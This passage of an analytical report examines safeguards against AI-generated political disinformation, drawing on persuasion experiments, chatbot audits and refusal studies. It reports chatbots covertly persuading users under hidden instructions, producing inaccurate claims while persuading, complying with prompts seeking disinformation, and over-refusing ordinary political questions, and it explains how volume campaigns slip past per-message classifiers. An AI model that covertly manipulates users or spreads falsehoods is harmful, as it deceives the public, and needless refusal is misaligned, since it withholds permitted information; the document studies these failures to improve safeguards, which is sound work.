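A message may hint at its intended audience, for example by mentioning pensioners, but the text doesn't show who receives it. Tailoring isn't a sign of harm either. *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026) had 16 models tailor texts both for and against the same false narratives, in ten languages. In *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study*, Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025) mention an earlier system that tailored corrections of political misinformation to each reader's demographics and personality.

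### How much ordinary politics is at stake

Politics is common in chatbot conversations, and abuse seems to be rare. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). About 5.75% of US conversations in its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Requests that broke its election rules appeared in about 0.002% of conversations. This figure is rough because it represents at most about five conversations in the sample. It also excludes any abuse that Anthropic failed to recognise.

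Taken at face value, these figures imply about 2,900 political conversations for every one that broke the rules. Blocking all political conversations would be worthwhile only if one abusive conversation did more harm than losing about 2,900 ordinary ones. The loss would be greatest when people most need information. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. Most of these users wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood.

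People could still ask about politics, but guidance would change the answers. Steering the generator away from persuasive wording would weaken editorials, campaign speeches and charity appeals, which are meant to persuade. Journalism would become vague if guidance steered away from controversial names, because a reporter can't explain a false rumour about a politician without naming the politician and repeating the rumour.

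### Misleading people with true statements

The campaign message about swimming could mislead pensioners even if every word is true. This would happen if the mayor planned to replace free swimming with free gym membership and the message left that out. A classifier that checks individual claims would give this message a high safety score, and stronger guidance could make it more common.

Persuasion experiments give some idea of how much influence could get past such a check. They test how messages affect people, so they don't measure a safeguard's over-suppression or incomplete exclusion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, and most of the models had instructions to change their minds. Telling a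 model to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Personalising the argument added only 0.43 points.

An automatic checker, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. In one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% otherwise. But the falsehoods may have been a by-product, because telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. This is weak evidence, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

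A commentary on experiments with voters, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), warns that models can spread uneven inaccuracies even when explicitly instructed to remain truthful. Their influence may also extend beyond opinions, as *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour.

In all these experiments, people discussed politics because a researcher had asked them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to daily life in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

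Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one conversation with open persuasion moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, that is a shift of about 1 percentage point compared with 21. There were few chances to make the hidden arguments. Users were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, but the subject came up in only two or three conversations over the eight weeks, and for 40% of users it never came up.

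A classifier reading those replies one at a time would have found an occasional remark about economic policy, which a helpful chatbot might also make. Guidance would therefore remove almost none of this kind of influence. The small effect is reassuring, but it concerns one policy and is little evidence about false claims on social media. It also weakens the case for broad suppression. Most persuasive political messages change few minds and are part of normal democratic life, whereas a single failure to block sexual content involving minors can do lasting harm to a child.

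### Checking claims against evidence

A developer could add a signal that compares each claim with reliable sources. This would help in the mayor example, because the bus-pass claim contradicts her published plans and the swimming claim agrees with them. The signal would also have to distinguish texts that assert a claim from texts that only quote it.

New claims are harder to score because nobody has had time to confirm or refute them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the signal gives confirmed claims a score of 0.98, refuted ones 0.05 and unconfirmed ones 0.50. At a guidance strength of 5, confirmed claims keep 90% of their weight before rescaling, and refuted ones keep almost none. Unconfirmed claims keep 3%, whether they are lies or accurate scoops. Raising the score for unconfirmed claims would preserve more of both.

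Publishing a correction doesn't always solve the problem either. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several chatbots gave misinformation about false claims before and after it wrote about those claims. However, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes research that found fact-checking articles could greatly improve a model's answers once included in its training data. The same research found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

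NPR ran its own test with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. They took 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by groups aligned with them, and wrote two questions about each: a neutral one and a leading one that assumed the claim was true. Six popular chatbots, all with internet access, debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a failure if it first presented the story as fact and only later mentioned doubts.

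Language also makes a difference. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (2026), Lin and Blachez of NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China falsehoods. Asked neutral and leading questions, the chatbots repeated the falsehoods 24% of the time in English and 33% of the time in Mandarin. Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to the sources available in each language. A fact-checking signal that searched the same sources would probably fail in the same cases.

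They also counted stock propaganda phrases that are slanted but not provably false. These appeared in 7% of the English answers and 18% of the Mandarin ones. A signal that detects only false claims would miss all of these phrases.

### Fewer refusals, more falsehoods

NewsGuard's regular audits sort chatbot answers into three groups, described in its *AI False Claims Monitor*. A chatbot can refute the false claim, give no useful answer, or repeat the claim, with or without a caveat. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (NewsGuard, 2025) compares results for ten chatbots a year apart. The last row is calculated by subtracting the two published rates from 100%.

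| Answer | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Refuted the claim | 51% | 65% |

Over that year the chatbots gained web search and stopped declining to answer questions about the news. The share of falsehoods almost doubled, but the share of correct refutations also rose. A single failure rate that combined falsehoods and non-answers would have fallen from 49% to 35% and obscured the rise in falsehoods. Answering more questions explains only part of that rise, because the share of falsehoods among answered questions also increased, from 26% to 35%.

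A later audit, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. The two audits used different claims, so the drop from 35% may not mean that chatbots had improved.

All these audits measure incomplete exclusion. The non-answers give some evidence of over-suppression, but only for questions about false claims. A chatbot that called every claim false would get a perfect score, although it would be useless for following the news. An audit could catch this by including surprising but true claims and counting how often the chatbot rejects them.

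### When the request shows the intent

A user's request sometimes makes the intention to deceive plain. In *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (2026), Blachez tested Le Chat on ten false claims about the war in Iran, using three kinds of prompt. In English, the chatbot repeated the falsehood in one of ten answers to neutral questions and six of ten answers to leading ones. When the prompt imitated a user seeking material to spread, it complied eight times out of ten. With so few prompts, the true rate for this last kind could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

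A filter on the request could have stopped many of those eight, because the prompt asked openly for a false news story. A classifier that guides the output may receive only the story, which reads like any other news report. But a request filter can't help when an innocent question leads the chatbot to a false source, or when a user hides the purpose.

Two studies tested whether naming an audience changes how often models refuse. Zugecova and colleagues collected 2,268 news articles by asking six models to support six false narratives, either for no specific audience or for one of seven groups, such as students or rural residents. Refusals fell from 5.2% with no audience to 4.5% when the request named a group and 3.5% when it also described the group. These percentages seem to be shares of all the articles, since they add up to the overall refusal rate of about 13%. If so, the refusal rate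 for each kind of request was three times as high, falling from about 16% to about 11%.

About four fifths of the refusals came from one model, Google's Gemma 2. Zugecova and colleagues also caution that targeting may not be the cause, because the targeted prompts were longer.

Leite and colleagues tested the same idea on a much larger scale, with eight models, 324 false narratives, 150 reader profiles and four languages. A model failed if it wrote the text without refusing or adding a disclaimer. The failure rate rose from 78.2% without a target reader to 82.2% with one. The increase was almost 8 percentage points in English but only 0.1 in Hindi, and one model, Llama, failed slightly less often. Targeting added only a little to an already high failure rate, since even the best model failed 52% of the time without a target reader.

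Models also refused more often when the narrative concerned religion, health or crime than when it concerned justice or the economy. Leite and colleagues report that certain names triggered refusals too, and that models refused 54.8% of prompts that mentioned Zelensky. But the rate was exactly the same for Hitler and for Nazism, which suggests that all three terms came from the same narrative and that the names themselves may not have mattered.

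Both studies measure only incomplete exclusion. Neither tested whether the models would write fact-checks, satire or honest campaign material on the same subjects, so a model that refused to write about vaccines at all would have looked safe. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

### Campaigns that no single message reveals

Suppose a newspaper receives 500 letters against a new tram line, apparently from 500 residents. Each letter gives an opinion that anybody might hold, and none contains a false claim about the tram. The deception is that one person had a language model write them all. Guidance scores each letter separately, and nothing in any single letter would cause guidance to change it.

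Real campaigns also rely on volume. According to Blachez, the pro-Kremlin Pravda network consists of 370 websites, of which 286 were active in April 2026, and seems designed to flood search engines and chatbots with propaganda. The chatbot Le Chat cited one of these sites as a source. In another answer, it cited a false story from a supposed European news site that had been registered one day before the story was published. Ownership and registration dates are strong evidence of deception, but neither appears in the text of an article.

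A company that runs its own model can look at everything an account does, so weak evidence adds up. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to a disinformation campaign, and each message a particular account requests is 1.1 times as likely to come from a campaign account as from an ordinary one. One message hardly changes the odds, but 150 messages multiply them by 1.1¹⁵⁰, or about 1.6 million, which raises the probability that the account belongs to a campaign to 94%.

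The calculation assumes that the messages are independent, which they rarely are. Someone who is merely interested in politics will ask about it repeatedly. Political parties, charities and newspapers also produce many versions of a message for different readers, so an account-level monitor could easily flag them. Such a monitor works best alongside other evidence, such as claims already known to be false or letters signed with invented names. Monitoring also raises privacy concerns, becomes weaker when a campaign uses many accounts, and doesn't work on models that people run on their own computers.

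A company could in principle use an account-level monitor to raise the guidance strength for a suspicious account, but this would be odd, because the company can close the account if the evidence is good. If it raises the strength on poor evidence, the user gets worse answers without knowing why.

### Pictures of events that never happened

A picture used as false news may show nothing harmful. A generated image of a flooded street becomes disinformation when someone captions it as last night's news from a real town, and the user can add that caption after the generator has finished.

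Developers have sometimes responded with broad rules. *Imagen Editor and EditBench* (2022) describes an image editor whose developers avoided photorealistic human faces as one way to limit convincing misinformation. The rule prevents realistic fake photographs of politicians but also harmless portraits, and it does nothing about the flooded street. *Moderator* (2024), which moderates image generators using detailed policies about context, describes the basic difficulty as knowing which content to moderate.

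*PC²* (2026) calls false political pictures of real people an understudied failure of commercial image generators. It measures incomplete exclusion by testing how often such pictures get through. The paper also proposes a filter that treats the impersonation of politicians as unsafe. Such a filter would need an exception for satire, since caricatures also show politicians doing things they never did. A fair audit of images or video would include caricatures, historical scenes and clearly labelled reconstructions alongside the false news.

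### What refusals and filters can stand in for

The refusal tests suggest where guidance would fail. A guiding classifier trained on similar examples would probably share the models' weakness on economic falsehoods. Evidence from filters is more relevant, because a classifier that can't recognise a complete false article is unlikely to do better on a half-written one.

But we can't infer guidance's failure rate from a refusal rate. Refusal can depend on the request, which may reveal the user's purpose, and the model either writes the article or doesn't. Guidance could produce something in between, such as an article with an added correction, or one without the clearest false sentence but with the insinuation intact. That insinuation would be harder to check than the original claim.

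A developer could use the four-message comparison to test guidance directly without spreading falsehoods about anything real. The developer would invent several hundred facts about imaginary towns and give them to the classifier as reference material. The generator would then write disinformation, fact-checks, satire and campaign messages about each fact, with and without guidance. To measure both errors, the developer would count the disinformation that remained and the harmless messages that disappeared or lost their point. Withholding some of the facts from the classifier would show how it treats claims that nobody has checked yet.
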